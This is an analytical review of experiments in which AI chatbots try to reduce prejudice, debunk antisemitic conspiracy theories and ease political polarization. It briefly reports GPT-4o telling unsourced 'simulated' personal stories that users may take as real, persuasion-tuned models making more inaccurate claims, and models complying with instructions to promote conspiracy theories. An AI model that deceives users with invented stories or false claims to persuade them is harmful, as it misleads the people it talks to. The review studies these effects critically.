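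A week later, the researchers could reach only 1,155 of the participants. The table gives results from the most heavily adjusted model, which accounts for differences in who took part and who came back. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (0 to 100) | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
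| Attitudes to rights (standard deviations) | 0.088 (0.025 to 0.157) | 0.087 (−0.019 to 0.204) |
| Intentions to act (standard deviations) | 0.231 (0.151 to 0.306) | 0.043 (−0.083 to 0.170) |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains diminished over the week. This fits the results for intentions well, since more than four fifths of that effect disappeared. The estimated effect on warmth also fell by more than half. But the estimated effect on attitudes hardly changed. It became less certain, mainly because fewer than half of the participants returned, so the follow-up was too small to establish whether an effect of this size had lasted.

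The near-identical figures for attitudes could also be a coincidence. Without adjustments, the effect on attitudes rose from 0.127 to 0.186 over the week. Perhaps the conversation continued to change people's attitudes after it ended, but it seems more likely that the treated participants who came back were friendlier to transgender rights than those who did not. The adjustments lowered the later figure to 0.087, and the result depends on how well they corrected for this difference.

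Intentions rose more than attitudes at first, which is odd because signing a petition requires more of a person than agreeing with a statement. One possible reason is that GPT-4o had just encouraged participants to take action. Someone who has told a chatbot that he is interested in contacting lawmakers may feel bound to give a consistent answer two minutes later, but that pressure would be gone after a week.

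### Placebos and dropouts

Participants in the control group went straight to the final questions. Crabtree and colleagues chose this design to compare the conversation with doing nothing, the comparison that matters to an organisation deciding whether to use such a chatbot. But the design cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of chatting with a friendly AI for several minutes, or from a demand effect. After six exchanges with a chatbot that plainly favours transgender rights, participants could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The Miami voters, by contrast, answered at least three days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

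Unequal dropout is a more serious problem. In the first session, 12.2% of the participants assigned to the conversation (about 174 people) quit, compared with 1.5% of the control group (about 22). If those who quit were mostly people who disliked the subject, the remaining group would look warmer even if GPT-4o had changed nobody's mind.

The researchers had measured everyone's warmth beforehand, so they could allow for the most obvious differences between those who left and those who stayed. They also calculated a worst case using Lee bounds. The control group kept about 11% more of its members than it would have at the other group's dropout rate, so the researchers assumed these surplus members were the least favourable to transgender people, removed them and compared the groups again. The effect on intentions stayed positive, at 0.07, but the estimates for warmth and attitudes fell below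 zero, to −2.0 points and −0.14 respectively.

The worst case is probably far from the truth, since some people must have quit because they were bored or the chat took too long. The immediate effect on warmth is therefore more likely real than not, though it may be smaller than 4 points. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, had the same problem with dropouts when they tested a simpler chatbot, which chose prewritten replies based on the topic of each message. They too found less prejudice against transgender people after adjusting for who dropped out, but their worst-case range also included zero.

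Roughly one in eight participants dropped out, even though they had signed up for a survey. Users of an AI companion can change the subject at any time, and those who most dislike transgender people may be the quickest to do so.

Two other studies did include a placebo. In the working paper *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations. Five weeks later, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. This makes it less likely that the results for GPT-4o came merely from enjoying a polite chat, though participants could still guess the purpose of a conversation about immigration.

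The other study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), used board games as the placebo topic and had very few dropouts. It also directly tested whether tailoring a message to the person makes it more persuasive.

### Does moral matching help?

Everyone who talked to GPT-4o was supposed to receive matched arguments, so Crabtree and colleagues could not test moral matching by comparing groups and used the transcripts instead. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how strongly GPT-4o had appealed to each of the five values in each conversation, and the researchers compared these scores with each participant's questionnaire answers.

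GPT-4o followed its instructions only loosely. In about nine out of ten conversations, it stressed fairness most. It talked somewhat more about loyalty or authority to people who valued them, but it appealed to both of a participant's two most important values in only 36% of conversations, and to neither in 16%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's safety training may favour the language of fairness, or that fairness is a natural way to argue for equal rights. A newer model might follow the same instructions more closely.

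This uneven performance let the researchers compare participants. Those whose top two values both appeared in the conversation ended up about 4.8 points warmer than those with neither, after adjusting for initial warmth, politics and other characteristics. A week later there was no clear difference. The paper's abstract says the analysis supports the idea that matching "played a key role". That is too strong for a correlation, and the paper itself calls the evidence suggestive.

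The study did not assign participants to good or bad matches. People who already cared most about fairness got a good match almost automatically, and they may also have been readier to accept an argument for equal rights. The researchers adjusted for participants' fairness and care scores, which reduces this problem. But the match also depended on the conversation. A participant who brought up equal treatment could prompt GPT-4o to keep discussing it, and may already have been starting to agree.

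The people who gave most weight to purity, loyalty or authority changed their attitudes less than others. Matching arguments to people's moral values should have helped most with this group, since a standard argument from fairness suits them least. They may have changed less because GPT-4o failed to match its arguments to their values, or because matching would not have worked anyway.

Argyle and colleagues did randomise. In May 2024, they used GPT-4 to argue against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on how far teachers should bring political topics into the classroom. Participants received one of four treatments:

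- a single message that was the same kind of argument for everyone
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and opinions
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4, with the same personal information, argued its case
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 gave no new arguments and asked questions to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds, a technique that therapists call motivational interviewing

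The researchers expected the treatments to become more effective in that order, but the first three shifted opinions by similar amounts, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. It had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. The successful treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The study was large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between treatments, so any benefit from tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that.

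Random assignment makes this better evidence than the correlation in the transgender study. Moral matching could still have an effect, because GPT-4 tailored its messages to facts such as age, religion and party, not to people's answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Crabtree and colleagues argue that personalisation may matter more when it runs through a whole conversation. But the six-turn argument in the other study was also personalised throughout, and it did no better than the single generic message. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to matched and unmatched versions of the same conversation.

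Companions often have far more information about their users than either model had. Over six months of conversation, a user might have told a companion about a transgender nephew they haven't spoken to since Christmas. An argument based on that relationship could work better than one based on the user's age and religion, but neither experiment tested anything so personal.

### Stories from a machine

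Human canvassers who used arguments without stories had no detectable effect, yet GPT-4 changed opinions with a single message of arguments. Timing may explain part of the difference. GPT-4's readers answered a survey immediately, while the voters who spoke to canvassers first answered one four days later, so the canvassers' arguments may have had a brief effect that faded before the survey.

Stories seem to help an AI persuade people. In the conversations about immigration, Costello and colleagues found that the largest changes were predicted by exchanges in which the AI asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict change. This is again a correlation, and participants who admit to a lack of experience may already be more open-minded.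 But it agrees with the canvassing experiment, in which people were randomly assigned to hear the stories or not.

Unlike a human canvasser, GPT-4o has no friends whose stories it can tell. Crabtree and colleagues describe one step of its instructions as building understanding through "shared values or personal stories (simulated)", while the poster by Bosley and colleagues lists the principle "Use evidence and personal stories". In a sample exchange built around loyalty, GPT-4o told a participant about a mother who had grown closer to her transgender son by supporting him, without giving her name or a source. The participant had asked to hear what such families "went through together", and may well have thought she was a real person. Whether such stories deceive people matters for judging whether the chatbot is manipulative, as well as how effective it is.

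### Policies and people

The feeling thermometer is the transgender study's most direct measure of how people feel about others. People's feelings about a group can differ from their views on policy. A person can support a law against discrimination and still feel cold towards the people it protects. Argyle and colleagues measured something close to this difference by asking participants, after trying to change their opinions, whether people on the other side of the issue were reasonable and deserved respect.

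Participants' respect for their opponents rose only after the two kinds of conversation about schools. It did not rise after the conversations about immigration, even though participants had moved towards their opponents' position. The researchers suggest that this was because GPT-4 had often used tolerance of diversity as an argument in the school conversations, so respect for other views was part of what it was arguing for. A chatbot that persuades someone to accept more immigrants may therefore not increase that person's respect for people who want fewer.

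The same study shows that this kind of persuasion works in more than one political direction. GPT-4 moved people with conservative views on immigration towards liberal ones, and people with liberal views on schools towards conservative ones. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to increase prejudice. They estimate that each conversation costs about 15 cents, so the cost would not stop many people who wanted to do this.

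## A chatbot that disputes antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitism often comes with false claims that a chatbot can dispute, such as that Jews control the world's media or exaggerated the Holocaust, whereas people can feel cold towards transgender people without being wrong about any particular fact. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could talk Americans out of believing such claims, and whether they would then think better of Jews. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research.

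### Debunking, small talk or a warning

In January 2025 the researchers surveyed 2,432 US adults, about a third each Democrats, Republicans and independents. Participants rated how favourably they viewed Jews and other groups, from 0 to 100, and then how likely various statements were to be true, including six antisemitic conspiracy theories. About half the sample, 1,224 people, rated at least one of the six above the midpoint of 50 and went on to the experiment. The most popular theory was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The least popular, with 267 believers, was that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated.

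Participants then described the theory they had rated highest, and their evidence for it, in their own words. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- The first group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which had instructions to persuade them that it was false.
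- The second group talked to Claude about the pros and cons of working from home.
- The third group had the same chat about working from home and then read a warning. It stated that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous, but it gave no counterarguments.

The researchers told Claude to make the strongest case it could in simple language, without flattery and mostly without scolding. *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, a set of slides by Rand, one of the researchers, gives examples of its arguments. Claude told people who thought Jews controlled the media that most big media owners are not Jewish and that Fox and MSNBC contradict each other daily. It cited the Nazis' own records of the killings to people who doubted the Holocaust. Some of its other points were weaker. For instance, it argued that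 Jews are less than 0.2% of the world's population, but someone who believes in a small secret elite already expects it to have few members.

### Weaker beliefs, similar feelings

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the group that only chatted about working from home (effect size 0.64), and 9.3 points more than in the warning group (0.46). The pattern held for each of the six theories, and political party made no significant difference. The effect was somewhat smaller among people who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories and among those who viewed Jews least favourably.

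The warning group helps check for demand effects, because people who read the warning could also guess which answer the researchers hoped for. If participants were only trying to please the researchers, the warning should have worked about as well as the debunking. It lowered confidence by only about 3.8 points (13.1 − 9.3) compared with the unrelated chat. Even if that whole drop was a demand effect, most of the debunking effect would remain.

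Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand effects cannot explain their results, which is slightly too strong. A participant who debates an attentive chatbot for several rounds may feel more pressure to concede something than one who reads a single message. The warning may also have irritated some people into standing firm, which would hide a demand effect in that group. But the warning is still a better safeguard than the transgender rights study had, since the control group there had no conversation.

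Feelings towards Jews barely changed on average. Favourability rose by 0.95 points more after debunking than after the unrelated chat (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 2.5). However, the effect depended on people's initial views, which the researchers had planned in advance to test. Among the 266 participants who had rated Jews below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more after debunking than after the unrelated chat (3.5 to 11.2) and by 6.1 points more than after the warning.

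These 266 people were only 22% of the believers. The other 78% held at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory and yet rated Jews at 50 or higher. Some of them may have hidden their dislike, but others probably do believe that a few Jewish families are too powerful without feeling hostile to Jews in general. The two results for favourability therefore fit together. A rise of 7.3 points in 22% of the sample adds about 1.6 points to the overall average. Since the overall rise was 0.95, everyone else must have changed by roughly

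(0.95 − 1.6) / 0.78 ≈ −0.8 points,

which is small enough to be chance.

The result for the 266 deserves some trust because Rabb and colleagues preregistered this analysis. A curve fitted to all the participants showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on drawing the line at exactly 50. However, each of the three groups had only about 90 of these people, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure of 7.3. ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), a press release, gives the improvement as 25%. This implies that these participants started at about 7.3 / 0.25 ≈ 29, so a typical one would have ended at about 37, still on the unfavourable side.

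Rabb and colleagues also infer that conspiracy theories help to cause prejudice against Jews, since disputing the theories reduced it. That is plausible, but Claude could have improved people's feelings more directly. For example, one of its replies about George Soros mentioned the $32 billion that his foundations have given away. The people whose feelings improved were also those who had viewed Jews least favourably, and their beliefs changed least, which does not fit their explanation well. Those who already viewed Jews favourably had less room for improvement, though.

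### Five weeks later

The researchers contacted all 1,224 participants again after five to six weeks, and 896 replied. In the debunking group, average confidence in the conspiracy theory fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after it, and was 70.3 at the follow-up.

- Immediate drop: 82.3 − 67.4 = 14.9 points
- Drop at the follow-up: 82.3 − 70.3 = 12.0 points
- Share of the drop that remained: 12.0 / 14.9 ≈ 80%

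Yet Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the effect remained, because the control group had also become less confident by then. Participants were chosen for their high ratings, and some of those ratings were high partly by chance. For example, a person might have seen an alarming video that morning or moved the slider too far. Such ratings tend to be lower the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The ratings hardly showed this on the first day, perhaps because participants remembered the answer they had given a few minutes earlier.

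If 49% of the original 13.1-point gap between the groups remained at the follow-up, the gap was then about 6.4 points. The debunking group was 12.0 points below its starting level, so the control group must have fallen by about 5.6 points (12.0 − 6.4) without any debunking. This rough calculation suggests that nearly half of the debunking group's drop at the follow-up would have happened anyway.

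The figure of 49% does not come from comparing the groups directly, however. Rabb and colleagues took their method from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, who used it in experiments on elections. It fits this equation to the participants' ratings:

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × starting rating

Both changes are measured from the starting rating. If b is 1, people kept all of their immediate change, and if b is 0, they kept none. The starting rating has its own term because an accidentally high first answer would make both changes look like drops. Rabb and colleagues found b was 0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.53.

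This method gives a more precise estimate than comparing the groups because it accounts for how much each person's belief changed, and a participant whom Claude never persuaded has no effect to lose. But the researchers randomised only which conversation people had, not how much their beliefs changed. Someone who was already losing interest in the theory might report lower confidence both times, and the estimate would include that drop as a lasting effect of the conversation.

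The simpler comparison of the groups at the follow-up also found less belief in the conspiracy theories after debunking. Among people who had started out unfavourable to Jews, it found no significant difference in favourability, although b for their favourability was 0.53. The comparison probably included too few people to show whether the improvement lasted. If 53% of the 7.3-point improvement had lasted, the effect would have been about 3.9 points. The margin of error was already 3.9 points on the first day, and over a quarter of all participants did not return. The study provides fairly good evidence that beliefs stayed weaker for five weeks, but little evidence either way on whether feelings towards Jews stayed more favourable.

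### Evidence as the active ingredient

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories had used evidence that was too general. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little, because believing these theories satisfies a need, such as for certainty or control. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer the specific reasons each of 2,190 believers gave for theories about subjects such as Covid-19 and the 2020 US election. After about eight minutes of conversation, belief had fallen by 16.8 points more than in a control group in one experiment and by 12.3 in another. In the first experiment, there was no rebound two months later. The 13.1-point drop for antisemitic theories is in the same range, despite those theories' long history and ties to religious and ethnic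 identity.

Believers' reasons vary too much for a leaflet to answer them all. In the antisemitism experiment, 112 people discussed the "Great Replacement", the idea that Jews are scheming to replace white Christians with other groups. Of the different claims they made in support of it, 60% came from only one person each.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why these conversations work by changing one feature at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 believers in all kinds of conspiracy theories talked to GPT-4 under different conditions, including these:

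| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| Instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Instructed to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the other features may have small effects. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the believer had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that debunking also worked when people thought the AI was human, so the effect does not depend on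 deference to a machine.

When it could not use facts, GPT-4 told more stories, drew more analogies and usually asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. The experiment therefore compared evidence with appeals to feeling, and evidence worked better. Other approaches can also help. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that believers became less convinced after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in their theories.

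Rabb and colleagues rely on this earlier research to attribute their results to factual correction. They did not test a version in which Claude discussed the antisemitic theory without using facts. The warning shows that a verdict alone has little effect, but it does not show which part of the conversation produced the results.

The failure of stories is surprising, because they seemed to help in the AI conversations about undocumented immigrants. Perhaps evidence is better at changing what people believe about a group, and stories are better at changing how they feel about it. That would fit the antisemitism experiment, where beliefs moved by 13 points and average feelings by only 1. To test this, researchers could randomly assign believers to hear either evidence or stories and measure both their beliefs and their feelings.

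### When the evidence is false

A claim can persuade people without being true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to people's moral values shifted opinions less than either. Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive.

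However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

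The false claims seem to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones.

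It is also unclear why making many claims persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI became no more persuasive than humans when the researchers constrained it, which cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. More claims could provide better evidence, be more likely to include the argument that matters to the listener, or just make the case seem strong. For conspiracy theories, the number of claims is probably not essential, because the shorter replies in *Just the Facts* contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well.

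Accuracy matters especially for a chatbot that discusses the Holocaust, because a believer who finds one false statement may take it as proof of a cover-up. Rabb and colleagues report no fact-check of Claude's claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. When they instructed GPT-4o to argue against conspiracy theories, about 4.5% of its claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8% when it argued for them. This suggests that a debunking chatbot rarely needs to invent evidence, though most of the theories in that study were not about Jews.

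The same study found that a chatbot can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can weaken it. Among participants who were unsure about a theory, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial. A companion that agrees with a user's suspicions about Jews might likewise seem better company than one that disputes those suspicions.

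Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the promotional effect to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Some of the remaining promotional effect came from true statements arranged to mislead, so persuasion with facts can still be manipulative. Among newer models told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied.

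### Who would talk to it?

The believers in these experiments had signed up for an online survey that turned out to include a debunking chatbot. Outside a survey, they would have to choose to talk to one, and Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). In the published reviews of the election experiments, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee made the related point that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than other people are.

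The researchers' public website, DebunkBot, has had more than 100,000 visitors, according to Rand's slides. But *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) says the site's users come from the part of the population least associated with conspiracy theories. Rabb and colleagues suggest building such chatbots into search engines and social media, or asking people trusted by believers to recommend them. In an interview in To Vima, Rand advised people to open the site on their own phone and get the believer to try it on the spot. That might work at a family dinner, but only if a relative is willing to raise the subject.

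*Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that debunking lowered belief by about 10.7 points even among people with fairly low trust in AI. But Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that people who suspect a plot may see the chatbot as part of it. Those who suspect this most strongly may never start a conversation with it.

An AI companion could reach believers who already use it, without having to recruit them. Users who have watched a video about the Rothschilds may mention it to the companion as they would to a friend, and the companion could then dispute the video's claims. They may also trust the companion more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey. But no experiment has tested whether they would listen or instead look for a companion that agrees with them.

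## Chatbots that speak as a member of another group

In synthetic contact, a chatbot speaks as a member of another group, so the user seems to hear from the group directly, although nobody from it takes part. The chatbots that argued for transgender rights and against antisemitic theories did not claim to belong to the groups they talked about.

Hermann and colleagues argue that an AI can offer kinds of contact that are hard to arrange between people. Users can talk to it in private, as often as they like and without fear of being judged, and it can help them with something they need. For instance, a company could give its car-repair assistant the persona of a woman, so that customers who think women know nothing about engines would keep getting good advice from one. Hermann and colleagues call this counter-stereotypical AI. They also see it as an advantage that such contact is harder to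 avoid. It could reach people who would never seek it out, but it would also take away their choice.

### Facing a bot instead of a person

Many partisans avoid talking to the other side, so a bot would be useful if they minded talking to it less. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, which includes the ten-minute experiment with the artificial Republican, tested this on 608 Democrats and Republicans. Participants repeatedly chose between discussing immigration with a member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for a period that the researchers kept adjusting. The member of the other party was a real person for half of the participants and a bot for the rest. Everyone had to do what they chose last.

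On average, participants found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for the bot. But most of this difference came from a minority who dreaded human opponents. The medians were 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so the typical partisan had little preference between the two.

The same researchers asked 500 partisans to guess, on a scale from 1 to 5, how the other party felt about environmentally friendly products. They also put the questions to the bots, which ran on GPT-4o and were instructed to answer as a typical party member.

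| Party | Members' actual average | Opponents' average guess | Bot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. The artificial Republican was still much closer to Republicans' real views than most Democrats' guesses were, so it could correct them. Republicans had less to learn because their average guess about Democrats was more accurate than the artificial Democrat. But individual Republicans were typically off by about 0.7 points in either direction, so the bot could still help some of them. After ten minutes of conversation, members of both parties guessed more accurately and felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party, but this part of the research had no control group.

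The researchers think the bots worked more by giving information than by being friendly. They had another model read the conversations, and it classified 46% of the party bots' messages as contradicting a stereotype. In one exchange, a Democrat described traditional values as closed-minded, and the Republican bot replied that people in the party interpret those values in many ways.

The 12-point difference in the ten-minute experiment may have another explanation. The researchers asked the Democrats who met the artificial Republican to play a non-partisan policy researcher, but gave no such role to the people who debated cats and dogs. Someone who has just spent ten minutes acting impartially may rate Republicans more impartially for a while. In a separate experiment with 1,104 Democrats, who were told only to learn how Republicans think, a five-minute chat raised warmth by 9.8 points. A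 week later the difference was about 1 point and no longer statistically significant.

### An opponent who agrees and an ally who doesn't

In most political conversations, a person's party and opinions go together. If a Democrat warms to a Republican after they talk about abortion, it is hard to tell whether the change came from meeting a Republican or from finding some agreement. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by varying a chatbot's party and opinion independently in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*.

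In September 2025, 1,983 US partisans each chose a political issue and described their position on it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to a version of GPT-4.1 that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. A Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot speaking as a Republican who also opposed them, or as a fellow Democrat who supported them. Each conversation lasted up to four exchanges.

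The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Participants began at about 74 degrees for their own party and 27 for the other, a gap of 47. The table compares the other three groups with the group that talked to an ally who agreed.

| Chatbot | Warmth to own party | Warmth to other party | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
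| Opponent who agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Ally who disagreed | −2.3 | +0.8 | −3.1 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

(The +0.8 and −0.7 are approximate figures, worked out from the other two numbers in their rows.)

The agreeing opponent had the largest effect, mostly by making people feel warmer toward the other party. Participants also came to see that party's position as about 11 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale. Their own opinions hardly changed in any group, so people can come to feel better about opponents while largely keeping their views on the issue.

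The result for the disagreeing opponent is less reliable, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only the participants who correctly recognised the chatbot's stance. They suspect the result came partly from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil.

All of these figures are measured against conversations with an agreeing ally. The researchers chose this comparison because people mostly discuss politics with those who share their party and their views. But the ally may itself have increased polarization, for example by making participants fonder of their own party. Every group had a political conversation, so the study cannot show how much of the 5.3 points came from the opponent reducing polarization and how much from the ally increasing it. The second possibility matters at least as much for AI companions, since it is easy to imagine a companion that shares its user's politics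 and agrees with everything.

At least four weeks later, 82% of the participants answered a second survey, which the researchers presented as unrelated. The differences in warmth and affective polarization were no longer significant, but people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as about 4 points further from their own position than the comparison group did.

### Is it progress to like your own party less?

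The disagreeing ally reduced affective polarization by 3.1 points, but about three quarters of that came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. The measure counts this the same as feeling warmer towards opponents, so someone who dislikes both parties equally would score zero. A Republican who worries about how Democratic colleagues treat him gains little if they only think less of other Democrats.

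The disagreeing ally may also have benefits, however. People who are less devoted to their party may find it easier to criticise its leaders or vote for someone else. They may also have learned something true, because parties do contain more disagreement than their members often assume. Participants' lasting view of their own party as less like-minded fits this idea. But Kim and colleagues measured how far apart people thought the parties were, not whether those beliefs were accurate, and the ally was invented. If few real Democrats hold the view it expressed, Democrats who conclude that the view is common have been misled about their own party.

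The ally's effect was also significant only among Democrats, whereas the agreeing opponent worked on both Democrats and Republicans. The agreeing opponent is therefore the better method for making people feel better about their opponents. The ally is more useful for reducing blind loyalty, which studies should report separately.

Participants' satisfaction was 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale after talking to a disagreeing ally, and 0.3 points lower after talking to an agreeing opponent, than after talking to an agreeing ally. Their trust in AI also fell. People in a survey finish such a conversation even if they enjoy it less, but a companion's user could ask it to stop playing the role.

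### Listening while disagreeing

A chatbot may not need a party at all. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4o-mini argue against 1,035 Americans' most extreme opinions on guns, the budget deficit, energy or the war in Ukraine. The chat window labelled it simply as "AI", and it didn't claim to speak for anyone. What the researchers varied, over two experiments, was its manner:

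- One version argued firmly and avoided any language that signals openness to other views.
- Another gave counterarguments but acknowledged the participant's view and hedged its own claims. Only the first experiment included it.
- A third did the same and also asked questions, as a good listener does.
- A control version asked about participants' experiences with firefighters.

Arguing with the chatbot made opinions less extreme whether or not it listened, with an effect of just under 0.3 for both the firm and listening versions compared with the firefighter chat. The chatbot's manner made much more difference to how warmly participants felt towards people who would disagree with them on the issue. Warmth was 0.23 standard deviations higher after the listening version than after the firefighter chat, and 0.55 higher than after the firm version. The firm version therefore seems to have made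 participants colder towards these people.

This is a reason not to judge a chatbot only by whether it changes minds. A companion could talk the man in the earlier example out of a false belief about immigrants and still leave him more irritated with the people who had told him for years that it was false.

Compared with the firm version, the listening version also left people more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them. People adopted some of the listening version's manners during the chat, but not when they replied to someone's opinion on another topic. Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the conversation, so they can't say whether the warmth lasted.

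In the experiments, polite disagreement from an AI without a persona was enough to make people feel warmer toward human opponents, so some of the effect of synthetic contact with an artificial Republican may come from its polite manner. The persona seems to add an example of what Republicans think. An artificial Republican can show a Democrat that Republicans care more about the environment than he thought, which a plain AI could do only by telling him about a survey. Researchers could compare the two by giving people the same information from a chatbot speaking as a Republican and from one speaking as an AI.

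### Pushing people to the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instructed chatbots to move people to the midpoint of a seven-point opinion scale. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans gave their views on US support for Ukraine, from stopping it (1), through keeping it at its current level (4), to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). Walter excluded everyone who already held the midpoint view. GPT-4o then had six minutes to persuade half of the participants to move towards it, using fact-checked arguments suited to the side they started on.

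The other half discussed Ukraine with a chatbot that Walter describes as neutral, but its instructions were to make participants feel validated and leave with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". This could have pushed people apart and made the persuasive chatbot look more effective by comparison.

That does not seem to have happened. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15% in the persuasion group, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and did not change in the control group. People who talked to the persuasive chatbot moved about 0.4 points closer to the midpoint than the control group did, although most participants in both groups kept their original opinion. About a month later, 70% of participants took another survey with a new design and a different researcher's name, and the difference was still significant.

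Participants' feelings changed less than their opinions. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot said they could better understand people with a very different opinion, but they did not like those people any more or think their moral values were more similar to their own.

In the second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared GPT-4o with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they succeeded, and with a written list of the same arguments. Participants moved towards the midpoint by similar amounts on average with all three methods, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Walter concludes that AI performs as well as people, but the change in the human group was not statistically significant either, and failing to find a difference does not prove that the methods are equally good.

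This experiment also lacked a group that nobody tried to persuade. Walter had again excluded people at the midpoint, so some of the remaining participants would probably have moved towards it by chance when they answered a second time, as the believers in antisemitic theories moved towards lower ratings. The one-month survey did not cover this experiment, so the evidence that the effect lasts applies to the AI on Ukraine, not to the comparison of AI with humans and text.

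Participants enjoyed talking to the AI most and felt it addressed their concerns best, but neither predicted whether they changed their opinion once Walter accounted for learning and trust. The AI made a median of five arguments per conversation, compared with three for the human persuaders. Among people who talked to the AI, each extra argument was associated with slightly less movement towards the middle. The AI may have been repeating itself, or it may have kept arguing with people who were not going to change their minds.

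The human persuaders also moved slightly towards the middle, but afterwards they said they understood the other side less well than before. Using an AI to persuade spares people this experience, but it also means that one fewer person talks to an opponent.

### What justifies the midpoint?

Walter argues that most people want less polarization but stop agreeing once someone names the opinion everyone should move towards. The centre of the scale then serves as a neutral reference point. It was also the most common answer in Walter's full sample, before any exclusions.

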